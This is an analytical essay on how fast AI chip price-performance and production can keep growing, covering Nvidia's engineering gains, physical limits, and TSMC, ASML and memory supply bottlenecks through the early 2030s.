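Most of the estimates also leave out electricity, cooling and buildings, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes about its own chart. It isn't clear whether including them would raise or lower the trend. In the Nvidia data, the fastest chips' FP16 performance per watt grew 55% a year, faster than their performance per dollar, so electricity costs per operation should have fallen faster than chip costs. But Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs and hardware costs of whole supercomputers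 both doubled every year. On their figures, performance per watt grew only 26% a year.

Epoch AI's 49% figure also mixes two kinds of price. Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin, while Google's and Amazon's chips are counted at roughly what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. Google's TPU v6e therefore appears to give about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as a GB300, but an outside customer would probably have to pay more for it. So far the effect on the average is small, since leaving out the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 would have lowered performance per dollar in the last quarter of 2025 by about 6%. If spending shifted towards chips that companies design for themselves, the average would rise even if the hardware did not improve.

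Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, which is its most serious gap for a forecaster in late 2026. It also uses a single price for the whole period for every chip except the H100 and H200, so it would miss later increases such as the rise of more than 15% in server prices that Nvidia announced in August.

If the price of a chip rises 15% and its performance stays the same, a dollar buys 13% less computing power (1 / 1.15 = 0.87). In a year when new hardware would otherwise have brought a gain of 49%, the gain shrinks to 30% (1.49 / 1.15 = 1.30). If the underlying gain is only 30%, it shrinks to 13%. The price rise cancels about four months of progress at the faster rate and about six months at the slower one. If prices then stay at the new level, growth returns to its old rate the next year, but from a lower starting point. A lasting slowdown would require prices to keep rising or hardware to improve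 more slowly.

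## Which engineering techniques produced the gains, and how much each has left

The best-known account of how engineers have made AI chips faster is *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a 2023 conference talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally. He showed that the peak speed of a single Nvidia chip running AI models had risen about a thousandfold in ten years, from 4 trillion to 4,000 trillion operations per second. He credited a factor of 16 to shorter number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2.5 to better manufacturing and 2 to sparsity, which lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero.

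Slides from the following year, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), extend the account to the B200, covering a 5,000-fold gain over twelve years. Dally explained the new breakdown in a talk at the National University of Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). Because the factors multiply, the table divides the credit in proportion to their logarithms. For example, a 16-fold factor gets 40% of the credit for a 1,000-fold gain, since the logarithm of 16 is 40% of the logarithm of 1,000.

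| Technique | Factor, ten years to the H100 | Share | Factor, twelve years to the B200 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 40% | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing | 2.5 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| More silicon per chip | none | 0% | 2 | 8% |
| Product | 1,000 | 100% | 4,800 | 100% |

Shorter numbers and complex instructions account for more than three-quarters of the thousandfold gain. Better manufacturing alone would have made chips 2.5 times as fast in ten years, or less than 10% faster each year.

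The two columns also show what produced the latest step, from the H100 to the B200. Shorter numbers doubled the speed, a second die (a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) doubled it again, and manufacturing added 20%. Complex instructions and sparsity added nothing. Dally said Nvidia had "kind of cheated", because what it calls one GPU is now two dies, both of which a buyer has to pay for.

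The overall pace has been steady. In 2021 Dally showed a version of the same chart at MLSys, a machine-learning conference, with a 317-fold gain over eight years. In all three versions, speed roughly doubles every year. The charts measure peak speed per chip, not speed per dollar.

Each technique's exact share of the gains depends on the counting method. The Next Platform attributes a factor of 4 to shorter numbers, which went from 32 bits to 8, and a factor of 100 to chip architecture. Dally instead counts the energy saved on multiplication, which is more than fourfold. Counting only the bits would halve the share from shorter numbers to 20%. Manufacturing accounts for a factor of 2.5 under both methods.

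### Shorter numbers

Shorter numbers save so much energy because a chip multiplies much as a person does on paper, combining every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Two 8-digit numbers need 64 small steps, and two 4-digit numbers need 16. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter, but the energy of moving a number only to half.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so engineers have to place those values carefully. Suppose a model's parameters range from −0.8 to 0.8, but nearly all of them lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Sixteen values spread evenly over the full range are about 0.11 apart. If the software instead treats everything above 0.2 as 0.2 and everything below −0.2 as −0.2, the 16 values only have to cover the narrower range, so they are about 0.027 apart. The few extreme parameters become less accurate, but the rest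 become four times more precise, which would otherwise take two extra bits.

Dally says this method, called clipping, makes four bits almost as good as six. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, gives each group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale, so it uses 4.5 bits per number.

Training is a hard test for short numbers because small rounding errors can build up over a long run. Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens using NVFP4, a 4-bit format. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that the model did about as well as an 8-bit version on most benchmarks, and that its prediction error became slightly worse only late in training.

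*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared 4-bit methods with 16-bit training on up to a trillion tokens. With the best 4-bit method, prediction error ended less than 1.2% above the 16-bit result for one model and less than 0.81% above it for another. Both models kept the last 15% of their layers in 16 bits. Training an 8-billion-parameter model with 4 bits in every layer became unstable after about 300 billion tokens.

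Such exceptions can greatly reduce the speedup from low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia rates Rubin, its 2026 generation, at 35,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers and 4,000 trillion with 16-bit numbers, a ratio of 8.75. If 15% of the arithmetic stays at 16 bits, that part takes longer than the other 85%, and the whole job runs only about four times as fast as it would entirely in 16 bits.

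Even for inference, common compression methods that work well at 4 bits lose significant accuracy below that (*ScaleBITS*, 2026). Many of the better results come from shortening only the model's stored parameters. This saves memory and bandwidth, but the chip can use faster arithmetic only if the numbers multiplied by those parameters, called activations, are short too. In *Bit-by-Bit* (2026), the best method averaged 56.9% across a set of tasks with 2-bit parameters, and 51.5% when the activations also had 2 bits.

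These losses may shrink. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) calls the damage at very low precision an open question, partly because some pessimistic studies left out the best methods of choosing the values. Dally thinks chips can go "quite a bit less than four bits". He also mentions codes that use short symbols for common values and average less than one bit per number. Such codes would reduce how much data a chip has to store and move, but the chip would still have to decode the numbers before multiplying them. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that the number of bits can keep falling as before.

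Numerical precision can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1. The step from 8 bits to 4 contributed a factor of two to Dally's total, so one more halving might double speed again. That seems plausible for some inference, but much less likely for training.

Rubin's shortest number format still has 4 bits, so Nvidia's latest gains came from something other than shorter formats. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), or 4.2 times as many as the H100. It is 4 times as fast as the H100 with 16-bit numbers and almost 9 times as fast with 8-bit numbers. Over four years, speed per transistor has therefore doubled for 8-bit numbers but has not improved for 16-bit numbers. Nvidia seems to have devoted more of the chip to short numbers, which it can keep doing only until there is little left to cut from the rest of the chip.

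### Complex instructions and the cost of moving data

Before a chip does arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and load the numbers. Dally puts the energy for these steps at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an older manufacturing process. A single multiplication and addition took 1.5 picojoules, so the steps before it used about twenty times as much energy.

Nvidia reduced the overhead by doing more arithmetic per instruction. The first tensor cores, in 2017, did 128 operations per instruction, which cut the overhead to 22% of the energy used for the arithmetic. A later instruction cut it to 16%, and Dally says it is about 11% on current chips.

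This technique is nearly exhausted. The older design used 21 units of energy in total for each unit that went into arithmetic, and a current chip uses 1.11. Eliminating the remaining overhead would save only about 10% of the current total.

Moving data offers more room for energy savings. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules. Reading one such number takes about 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit, about 50 from across the chip, and 640 from a separate memory chip. In an experimental Nvidia accelerator, arithmetic used 47% of the energy and moving data used most of the rest, so eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would have cut the total by only about half.

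Another Nvidia prototype did about 96 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with about 9 trillion for the H100. Much better efficiency is therefore possible, but part of the tenfold difference comes from techniques already discussed. The prototype used 4-bit numbers, while the H100 used 8-bit numbers, and half of the prototype's inputs were zero. It also ran at a very low voltage and measured only 0.153 square millimetres.

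Engineers can also keep existing arithmetic units busier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* describes several ways Rubin does this. For example, it can start the next step of a calculation on data that is ready, instead of waiting for the whole batch, and its chips exchange fewer messages to stay coordinated. Dally says software tuning alone made the H100 2.5 to 3 times as fast on a set of benchmarks within six months. No chip can exceed its peak speed, so one that reaches 40% of its peak could in principle become at most 2.5 times as fast through such changes.

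### Sparsity

Developers produce the two zeros in every four numbers that Nvidia's chips need by setting the parameters closest to zero to exactly zero (pruning), then retraining the rest to compensate. The software stores only the remaining parameters and a short index of their positions, and the chip does half as many multiplications.

In practice, the gain from sparsity is usually smaller than the factor of two in Dally's breakdown. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, tested it on three generations of Nvidia GPUs and found that switching to a shorter number format, if one was available, was both faster and more accurate than adding sparsity. The index is part of the reason, because a sparse model with 4-bit numbers needs 2 bits per original parameter for the values and 1 for the index, as much as a full model with 3-bit numbers.

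On chips already using their shortest format, sparsity made the main layers 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. A complete model on an H100 processed prompts 27% faster. The model needed a lot of retraining, and it recovered its ability to predict text long before its ability to solve maths problems. In 2026 two widely used inference tools, vLLM and LLM Compressor, dropped support for this kind of sparsity because few people used it.

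Results on AMD hardware were worse. In *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026), sparsity did not speed up any of the model's layers on the MI300A. Pruning without retraining also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 6.4 to 231.

Leaving out the factor of two reduces Dally's thousandfold gain to 500-fold. Gentler pruning might be more useful. *SlideSparse* (2026) reports that models keep more of their accuracy with two zeros in every eight parameters, but current chips don't run such models any faster. Perfect hardware support would make them at most a third faster, since three-quarters of the multiplications would remain.

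Nvidia's Rubin chip can also skip less relevant tokens in attention, the part of a model that relates each word to earlier text. According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia says this makes some attention steps about twice as fast. The whole model speeds up by less, because attention is only part of the computation.

### What better manufacturing still adds

The names of process nodes exaggerate how much transistors have shrunk. Dally says the spacing of the metal wires fell by slightly less than a factor of three between the "28-nanometre" and "4-nanometre" nodes, whose names imply a sevenfold reduction. The blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* puts the real size of transistors on "2-nanometre" chips at about 45 nanometres.

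Manufacturers can still fit more transistors into the same space. *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU*, by Mark Liu, then chairman of the chip manufacturer TSMC, and Philip Wong, its chief scientist, compares two generations of Nvidia chips with dies of nearly the same area. The earlier one has 54 billion transistors and the later one 80 billion, about 50% more.

Greater density lowers the cost of each transistor only if the cost of processing a wafer rises more slowly than density does. A 2023 article in Asterisk magazine cites industry estimates that cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, at the 28-nanometre node, and later rose to a level last seen around 2005. If those estimates are right, shrinking transistors still saves energy and allows faster chips, but it no longer makes each transistor cheaper.

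On-chip memory adds to the problem. *Semiconductors will see an end of history* quotes the AI researcher Tim Dettmers, who says that shrinking this memory used to make it faster but no longer does. The arithmetic units beside it still get smaller, so a chip can gain more of them without gaining the ability to supply them with data.

Nvidia has also made chips faster by giving them more power. Dally's 5,000-fold gain in speed came with a 1,250-fold gain in speed per watt, which implies that power use rose fourfold. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the power rating of the fastest Nvidia GPUs rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. *Semiconductors will see an end of history* puts electricity at perhaps only 5% to 10% of a data centre's costs. The greater difficulty is removing the heat from an area as small as a chip.

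Dally expects diminishing returns from future manufacturing processes. If the threefold gain he attributes to manufacturing improvements over twelve years continued at the same rate until 2030, it would add a little over 40%.

### Epoch AI's model of the physical limit

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates how fast GPUs can get before transistors stop shrinking. From data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that two variables explained 95% of the variation in speed. They were transistor size and the number of cores, the small processing units on a chip:

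log(speed) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log(cores) − 0.40 × log(transistor size)

The logarithms are to base 10, speed is in FLOP/s and transistor size is in nanometres. Doubling the number of cores raises the predicted speed by about 89%. Halving transistor size without adding cores raises it by about 32%, although smaller transistors also make room for more cores.

Epoch AI then projected both trends forward a thousand times with different assumptions about their limits. In each projection, transistors shrink to a minimum size, usually between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. Designers can still add cores after that by using fewer transistors per core, until the cores no longer work well. The median date is 2030 for the limit on transistor size and 2033 for the limit on cores. Speed levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers.

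Rubin's 32-bit speed is 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so it reached the predicted range in 2026. But Rubin has two dies, and each alone is below the range. This comparison neither confirms nor refutes the ceiling.

The ceiling also has little bearing on the arithmetic that matters most for AI, because the model considers only 32-bit numbers and excludes tensor cores, the units that execute Nvidia's complex instructions. The model therefore omits the two largest factors in Dally's breakdown, shorter numbers and complex instructions. With 4-bit numbers, Rubin does 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 35 times the top of the predicted range.

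The dates are also uncertain because Epoch AI measured transistor size by the name of the process node, which it acknowledges seems to be a made-up quantity. It kept the measure because node names have closely followed the smallest real dimension of transistors. But manufacturers can choose smaller names even after transistors start shrinking more slowly, so a node named 0.7 nanometres would not mean that transistors had reached the size of an atom.

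### Possible successors

Manufacturers can add transistors without shrinking them by joining several dies in one package. Chipmaking machines can't produce a die larger than about 800 square millimetres, but Liu and Wong say TSMC's packaging can hold six dies of that size. They forecast a GPU with a trillion transistors within a decade, about three times as many as Rubin has.

Combining several dies in one package mainly produces larger chips. Epoch AI points out that a bigger GPU can be faster without offering more speed per dollar. Using smaller dies can save some money because each is less likely to contain a defect, but the packaging adds cost. Stacking dies vertically saves energy by shortening the distance data travels, but it also makes heat harder to remove.

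Liu and Wong expect what they call energy-efficient performance, which is energy efficiency multiplied by speed, to keep tripling every two years, as it has for fifteen years. This measure rises faster than either of its components. If both improved equally, each would grow about 32% a year, which is still substantial. However, Liu and Wong work at a company that sells the technology, and their measure doesn't include price.

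Systems that fill a whole rack can make useful work cheaper as well as making machines bigger. A large model has to run on many chips at once, and slow connections leave those chips idle. Nvidia says its 72-chip Rubin rack produces tokens at one-tenth the cost of the equivalent Blackwell rack. Rubin's peak 4-bit speed is only about 3.5 times Blackwell's, so much of the claimed saving must come from better connections, faster memory and other improvements. But the tenfold figure is for one model doing highly interactive work. For training, Nvidia projects that Rubin will need a quarter as many chips as Blackwell, which is close to the difference in peak speed.

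Stacked memory can also reduce costs when chips spend most of their time waiting for data. Rubin's memory delivers 19.2 terabytes a second, about 2.5 times as much as the B300's. *Semiconductors will see an end of history* argues that stacks can't keep growing cheaply, because each layer costs more than the one below it and is farther from the processor. A more radical design, with small arithmetic units inside the memory, could eliminate much of the data movement, but the post leaves open whether it would make memory bandwidth cheaper.

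Specialised chips have less of an advantage over GPUs than they once did. Instruction overhead is now 11%, so removing instructions entirely would save little. A chip built for a single model can go further by fixing the model's parameters in the hardware, as the start-up Taalas appears to be doing. Such a chip would be very fast, but it couldn't run a different model, and developers replace models often. Dally cites DeepSeek's V3 as an example of the risk, because its unusual attention method might not have run well on hardware designed too closely around earlier models.

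Optical computing would replace electrical signals with light, but its components are 10 to 100 times larger than transistors. Several start-ups have switched from building optical computers to optical connections between ordinary chips. Those connections would do more to help large systems than to reduce the cost of arithmetic.

Chips could also become cheaper without technical progress. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it charges around four times what its chips cost to produce. If competition cut the margin to 50%, the price would halve. *Semiconductors will see an end of history* predicts such competition once chips stop improving, since other manufacturers usually catch up in about ten years.

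Chips would also stay in use longer if nothing better replaced them. At 8% interest, paying off the $40 billion of chips in the earlier example costs $10 billion a year over five years, but only $6 billion a year over ten. Lower margins and longer use would each reduce costs once, without restoring steady growth.

Suppose, roughly, that shorter numbers can still provide a 2x gain, complex instructions 1.1x, sparsity 1.5x and manufacturing 1.4x, for a combined gain of almost 5x. In 2024 Dally expected another 10x gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. If price-performance keeps growing 41% a year, a 5x gain would sustain that growth for a little under five years and a 10x gain for a little under seven. Halving Nvidia's prices would add about two years, and doubling the life of a chip about one and a half.

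On these assumptions, known techniques would sustain the trend into the early 2030s, and cheaper, longer-lasting chips might extend it to the mid-2030s. The estimate is optimistic in counting all of these gains as full cost reductions, and pessimistic in assuming that nobody will invent anything important.

Forecasters have made that mistake before. Asterisk's most pessimistic scenario assumed that slow memory would limit growth in training compute to a factor of three by 2030, which is about one year's growth at the recent rate of 3.6 times a year. Dally's own list also changed as 8-bit and then 4-bit floating-point formats arrived. Many ideas failed too, including one of Dally's early designs for sparsity, which he now describes as almost exactly the wrong approach.

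Past gains may still be a poor guide to future ones. The K20X, a chip for graphics and scientific computing, did AI arithmetic with needlessly long numbers and a separate instruction for each small step, so engineers had a lot of waste to remove. Most of it is now gone. The largest remaining mismatch is between fast arithmetic and slow memory, especially when a model is writing text, and reducing it is probably the best chance for another large gain.

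## How fast chip production can expand

Better designs give each chip more computing power, but AI companies also want many more chips. TSMC makes nearly all of them and can't raise output quickly. When Google wanted more of its TPUs in late 2025, TSMC offered perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026, according to Dylan Patel.

### Why the price rises first

If demand for AI chips doubles at every price but manufacturers can make only 20% more chips in the first year, the price has to rise until buyers want no more than that. On the constant-elasticity curve used earlier, the price rises by 67% if the elasticity of demand is 1, and almost triples if it is 0.5. It returns to its original level once output has doubled, provided the chips still cost the same to make. Rents in 2026 partly followed this pattern. If sellers hold their prices down, buyers have to wait for chips.

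How long output takes to double depends on the slowest step in production. Dylan Patel says a chip factory (fab) takes two to three years to build, while a data centre takes less than one. In March 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) predicted that TSMC would fall short of demand for another two years because it had run out of cleanroom space. The shortage is worst on N3, the 3-nanometre process that all the main families of AI chips are adopting this year. 张's *台积电法说会* reports that in October TSMC announced one more N3 fab, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028. TSMC's second Arizona fab is standing, but workers are still installing its machines, and production won't begin until the third quarter of 2027.

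The hardest machines to get are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. It builds and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several planes and puts it together again. Customers wait more than a year between order and delivery, according to Jacob's *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*.

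AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI thinks HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. HBM takes about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory, and Chiam and colleagues expect the newest kind to take nearly four times as much. Memory makers also have less reason than before to give up ordinary memory for HBM, because the shortage has made the two about equally profitable.

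If sales of phones and computers fell 25%, the silicon freed could meet only 20% to 27% of 2026's HBM demand. Chiam and colleagues calculate that such a fall would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of that demand, counted in bits, but the same silicon would yield only a third or a quarter as many bits of HBM.

Advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, was the main bottleneck a few years ago. It has eased because packaging is simpler than making chips and TSMC can outsource some of it.

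Manufacturers have also been cautious because their industry has gone through many booms and busts. TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began. Dylan Patel says each company in the supply chain tends to build a little less than its customers ask for, and that the gap widens further up the chain. TSMC now plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, but most of the fabs this pays for won't produce anything for years.

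### Where threefold growth comes from

Dwarkesh Patel divides the leading developers' threefold yearly growth in compute into three factors. Manufacturers cut chips from discs of silicon called wafers.

compute produced = compute per wafer × advanced wafers made × AI's share of those wafers

He estimates that better chips multiply the total by 1.4 each year, new factories by 1.2, and AI's growing share of advanced wafers by 1.8, for a combined factor of 3.02. The growing share is the largest factor and the only one with a fixed upper limit, because AI can't use more than 100% of the wafers. Once the share stops rising, the combined factor falls to 1.4 × 1.2, or about 1.7.

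Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI chips, together with the ordinary processors and networking chips that surround them, take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026. In their model, the share rises to 86% in 2027. Another year of 1.8-fold growth from the 2026 share would require 108%, so the slowdown would already begin in 2027. The table is based on the assumptions that the other two factors stay the same and that AI takes every remaining N3 wafer in 2028.

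| Year | AI's share of N3 | Growth from rising share | Growth in compute produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60% | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 2027 | 86% | 1.43 | 2.4 |
| 2028 | 100% | 1.16 | 2.0 |
| 2029 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

These rates describe annual chip production. Growth in the stock of working chips slows later. If production had tripled every year for a long time and then grew 1.7-fold a year, the stock would still grow 2.1-fold in the first year of slower production growth and 1.9-fold in the second.

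The starting figure of three may be slightly too high for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown by a factor of 2.5 a year. The leading developers can grow faster than that by taking a larger share of the chips. If the factors of 1.4 and 1.2 are right, AI's rising share of wafers contributed a factor of about 1.5 to industry growth instead of 1.8, and the coming slowdown is somewhat milder.

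How much chips improve each year depends on the number format. Rubin improved on the H100 fourfold at 16 bits and almost ninefold at 8 bits, but it has two dies instead of one. Per die, the gain over four years was about 19% a year at 16 bits and 46% at 8 bits. Assuming that chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year fits the recent past if developers keep moving to shorter number formats, but is too optimistic if they don't. With 19% improvement, overall growth would be only about a factor of 1.4 a year unless AI's share of chip production rose.

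AI's share of N3 wafers is a weaker limit than it looks, because N3 is only one process. That share is rising partly because Nvidia is moving to N3 from an older process, which frees wafers on the older one, and partly because phone makers are moving to N2, TSMC's newest process. N2 chips made up 8% of TSMC's sales in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3% in the second, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*. When AI chips also move to N2, they can again take wafers from phones.

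Shifting wafers from phones to AI chips during 2026 would bring a fairly small gain in AI chip production. Chiam and colleagues estimate that TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips if AI got a quarter of the N3 wafers that phone makers had planned to use. That is about 4% of JPMorgan's forecast for AI chip shipments in 2026, though Rubin is more powerful than most of the chips in that forecast. Each extra Rubin chip would also need memory, which the three-factor breakdown leaves out.

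### Lithography machines up to 2030

New factories need EUV machines, so ASML's output is a check on the factor of 1.2. Dylan Patel estimates how much compute the machines can support, measuring compute by the electricity the chips draw, as the industry often does. One gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. That makes 1.1 million passes, and the memory and supporting chips bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time does about 590,000 passes a year, so producing a gigawatt of chips a year takes about three and a half machines.

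These machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data centre costs about $50 billion. Buyers of AI chips could easily afford to pay ASML twice as much, but ASML still couldn't make more machines straight away.

In March 2026 Dylan Patel estimated that factories already had 250 to 300 machines, and expected ASML's output to rise from about 70 a year to a little over 100 by 2030. ASML has since raised its plans. In July ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 standard EUV machines, planned 30% more for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. That would bring capacity to about 110 machines in 2028, two years sooner than Patel expected. According to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026), by October ASML was considering perhaps a dozen more, but said it would still fall short of demand in both years. The first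 part of its new site won't open until 2029.

If the world had 275 machines at the start of 2026 and ASML's output stays at 110 a year after 2028, there will be about 755 by the end of 2030. This is growth of 22% a year, compared with 20% on Patel's older figures. The factor of 1.2 is therefore still a good estimate, though it may be slightly low because newer machines also process wafers faster. However, some of the machines will go to memory makers. TSMC says its total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). It is putting most of its new capacity into advanced processes, so advanced capacity should grow faster than the total.

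By the same arithmetic, AI seems to have more room to take capacity from other products than the N3 figures suggest. Dylan Patel expects about 20 gigawatts of new capacity in America in 2026. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, that would occupy about 70 machines, only a quarter of those in place at the start of the year. This comparison is rough because it leaves out other countries and most of this year's chips aren't Rubin. But many EUV machines are used for older or newer processes than N3, or belong to Intel, Samsung and the memory makers. Moving that capacity to AI would mean converting factories or redesigning chips, which takes longer than reordering TSMC's queue of customers. AI's share of capacity could therefore keep rising after 2027, though probably more slowly.

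If the 700 machines in Patel's estimate were all used for AI, they could supply about 200 gigawatts of chips a year in 2030, or ten times America's additions in 2026. Patel doesn't expect all of them to be used that way.

AI companies could also make chips in older factories. Dwarkesh Patel raised the idea of using 7-nanometre lines, like those that produced the A100. In 16-bit arithmetic, an A100 is about a sixth as fast as one of Rubin's two dies, so each wafer would yield roughly a sixth as much compute, or more with a modern design. Dylan Patel thinks this could happen if compute becomes valuable enough, but not on a large scale.

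### How lead times grow with scale

Output can also grow more slowly because each expansion is a bigger project than the last. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a single AI company would take to go from planning compute to using it, at different levels of spending.

| What the company needs | Spending | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
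| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a fab | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI concludes that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. It assumes that investors will fund one step and see what it earns before deciding on the next, rather than commit to a thousandfold expansion at once. Longer projects therefore mean longer waits between decisions.

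At the time, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion worth by about 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment moves the date to about 2035. An extra year for each tenfold increase alone would delay a 67-fold expansion by less than two years, but the delay reaches five years because the waits accumulate from one step to the next.

The estimate of a year per tenfold increase depends heavily on the table's last row. Up to $30 billion, lead times rise to about two years over three tenfold increases, or eight months for each. Epoch AI uses eight months as its starting point when it discusses how wrong it could be, and says that four months is plausible.

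The assumption that investors would be cautious now looks less accurate than the construction times. OpenAI and Anthropic have since each committed hundreds of billions of dollars, long before they could know what the earlier steps would earn. Companies in a hurry can also build data centres faster than the times in the table. Amazon has built some in eight months, and xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus centre in 122 days. Nobody has sped up the construction of a leading-edge fab nearly as much, so the table's last row is the most convincing.

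Longer lead times would slow growth in a company's total compute before they slowed growth in its largest training runs. Epoch AI thought developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their total compute for training.

### Skilled workers and the 10³⁶ limit

*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, 2025) examines what could limit the growth of AI chip manufacturing over ten years and identifies a shortage of skilled people as a bottleneck. It concludes that expanding manufacturing is unlikely to bring cumulative compute capacity above 10³⁶ FLOP by 2034. That makes some early dates for transformative AI less likely, but the paper still considers a large expansion plausible.

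The limit is loose if it refers to all the operations that the world's AI chips could perform by then. Epoch AI counts roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025. If each did 10¹⁵ operations a second continuously, together they would do about 6 × 10²⁹ in a year. If that annual figure tripled every year, the total by the end of 2034 would be about 2 × 10³⁴, a fiftieth of the limit. To reach the limit, annual compute would have to grow nearly fivefold every year. The result is therefore evidence against explosive growth in chip production, but not evidence that growth will fall below the recent trend.

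The labour shortage is more serious for some jobs than for others. Dylan Patel guesses that Carl Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people making the mirrors for ASML's machines, all of them highly specialised. ASML's chief executive says that Zeiss does not currently limit output. Technicians who maintain the machines in a fab are also scarce, but an entry-level course takes only eight to ten weeks and a full qualification about two years. An industry willing to pay could train technicians much faster than optical engineers.

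### Whether AI could speed up chip manufacturing

If AI could do much of the work of making chips, production might grow faster just as AI became more valuable. A Samsung engineer who develops AI systems for one of the company's American fabs argues that the gain would be modest. The engineer imagines AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, along with working humanoid robots. The engineer estimates that over the next two or three years, total chip manufacturing capacity would then grow 8.4% to 9.1% a year instead of 7%, and capacity for advanced chips 16.8% to 18.2% instead of 14%.

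The argument is that most of the delay is physical. Such an AI could plan a factory, train technicians and analyse defects far faster than people do, but it would still have to wait for wafers, which go through thousands of steps and can take months to finish. Engineers don't fully understand how those steps affect one another, so they have to make real wafers, study the faulty chips, adjust the process and try again. It has usually taken one to two years to bring a leading-edge process up to a good yield (the proportion of chips that work). An EUV machine takes seven to nine months to assemble and install, and concrete needs about a month to reach full strength. Robots would add little, because machines already do nearly everything in a modern fab except maintenance and repairs.

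The engineer is 70% to 80% confident in this account of the bottlenecks but calls the size of the speed-up a guess. The engineer's first-hand experience makes the account of yield especially credible. The growth figures are less credible, and ordinary investment may already have overtaken them. ASML's plans imply that the number of EUV machines will grow by about 25% a year up to 2028, without help from superhuman AI. That is faster than the engineer's best case for advanced chips. The engineer wrote that a rise in ASML's output from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years would be a reason to reconsider. ASML's current plans would cover a third or more of that increase by 2028.

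A more basic objection is that physical delays limit how soon a factory can open, but not how many factories companies can build at once. Concrete takes a month to harden whether there is one building site or fifty. If chips could do knowledge workers' jobs, chip production would attract trillions of dollars, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. Besides improving work inside the fab, AI labour could help every supplier expand, down to the companies that make parts for ASML's suppliers.

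Even so, the first few years would probably look much as the engineer expects. If a boom started tomorrow, ASML would first have to enlarge its own factories and build the machines, and chipmakers would then have to finish their fabs and reach good yields. Over ten years, the engineer's range implies 27% to 44% more advanced capacity than the 14% baseline, but by then investors would have had time to pay for several rounds of expansion, so the estimate is much more useful for 2028 than for 2036.

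AI could raise output sooner by getting more from existing factories. If 70% of a fab's chips work and better analysis raises that to 90%, the fab produces 29% more working chips from the same wafers. A fab can make that gain only once, and many mature production lines have less to gain. Better chip designs could add more, but the engineer left them and better algorithms out of the estimate.

### A shortage or a lasting slowdown

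A shortage and a lasting slowdown can both leave AI companies with fewer chips than they want. A shortage is temporary, because high prices pay for new factories that eventually close the gap between supply and demand. During a lasting slowdown, output may meet demand at the going price and still grow less each year than it used to.

If growth in compute fell from 3.0x to 1.7x a year for three years and then recovered, compute would end up about 1.6 years behind the old trend and stay that far behind. If growth never recovered, each further year would bring only as much progress as six months on the old trend, so the delay would keep getting longer.

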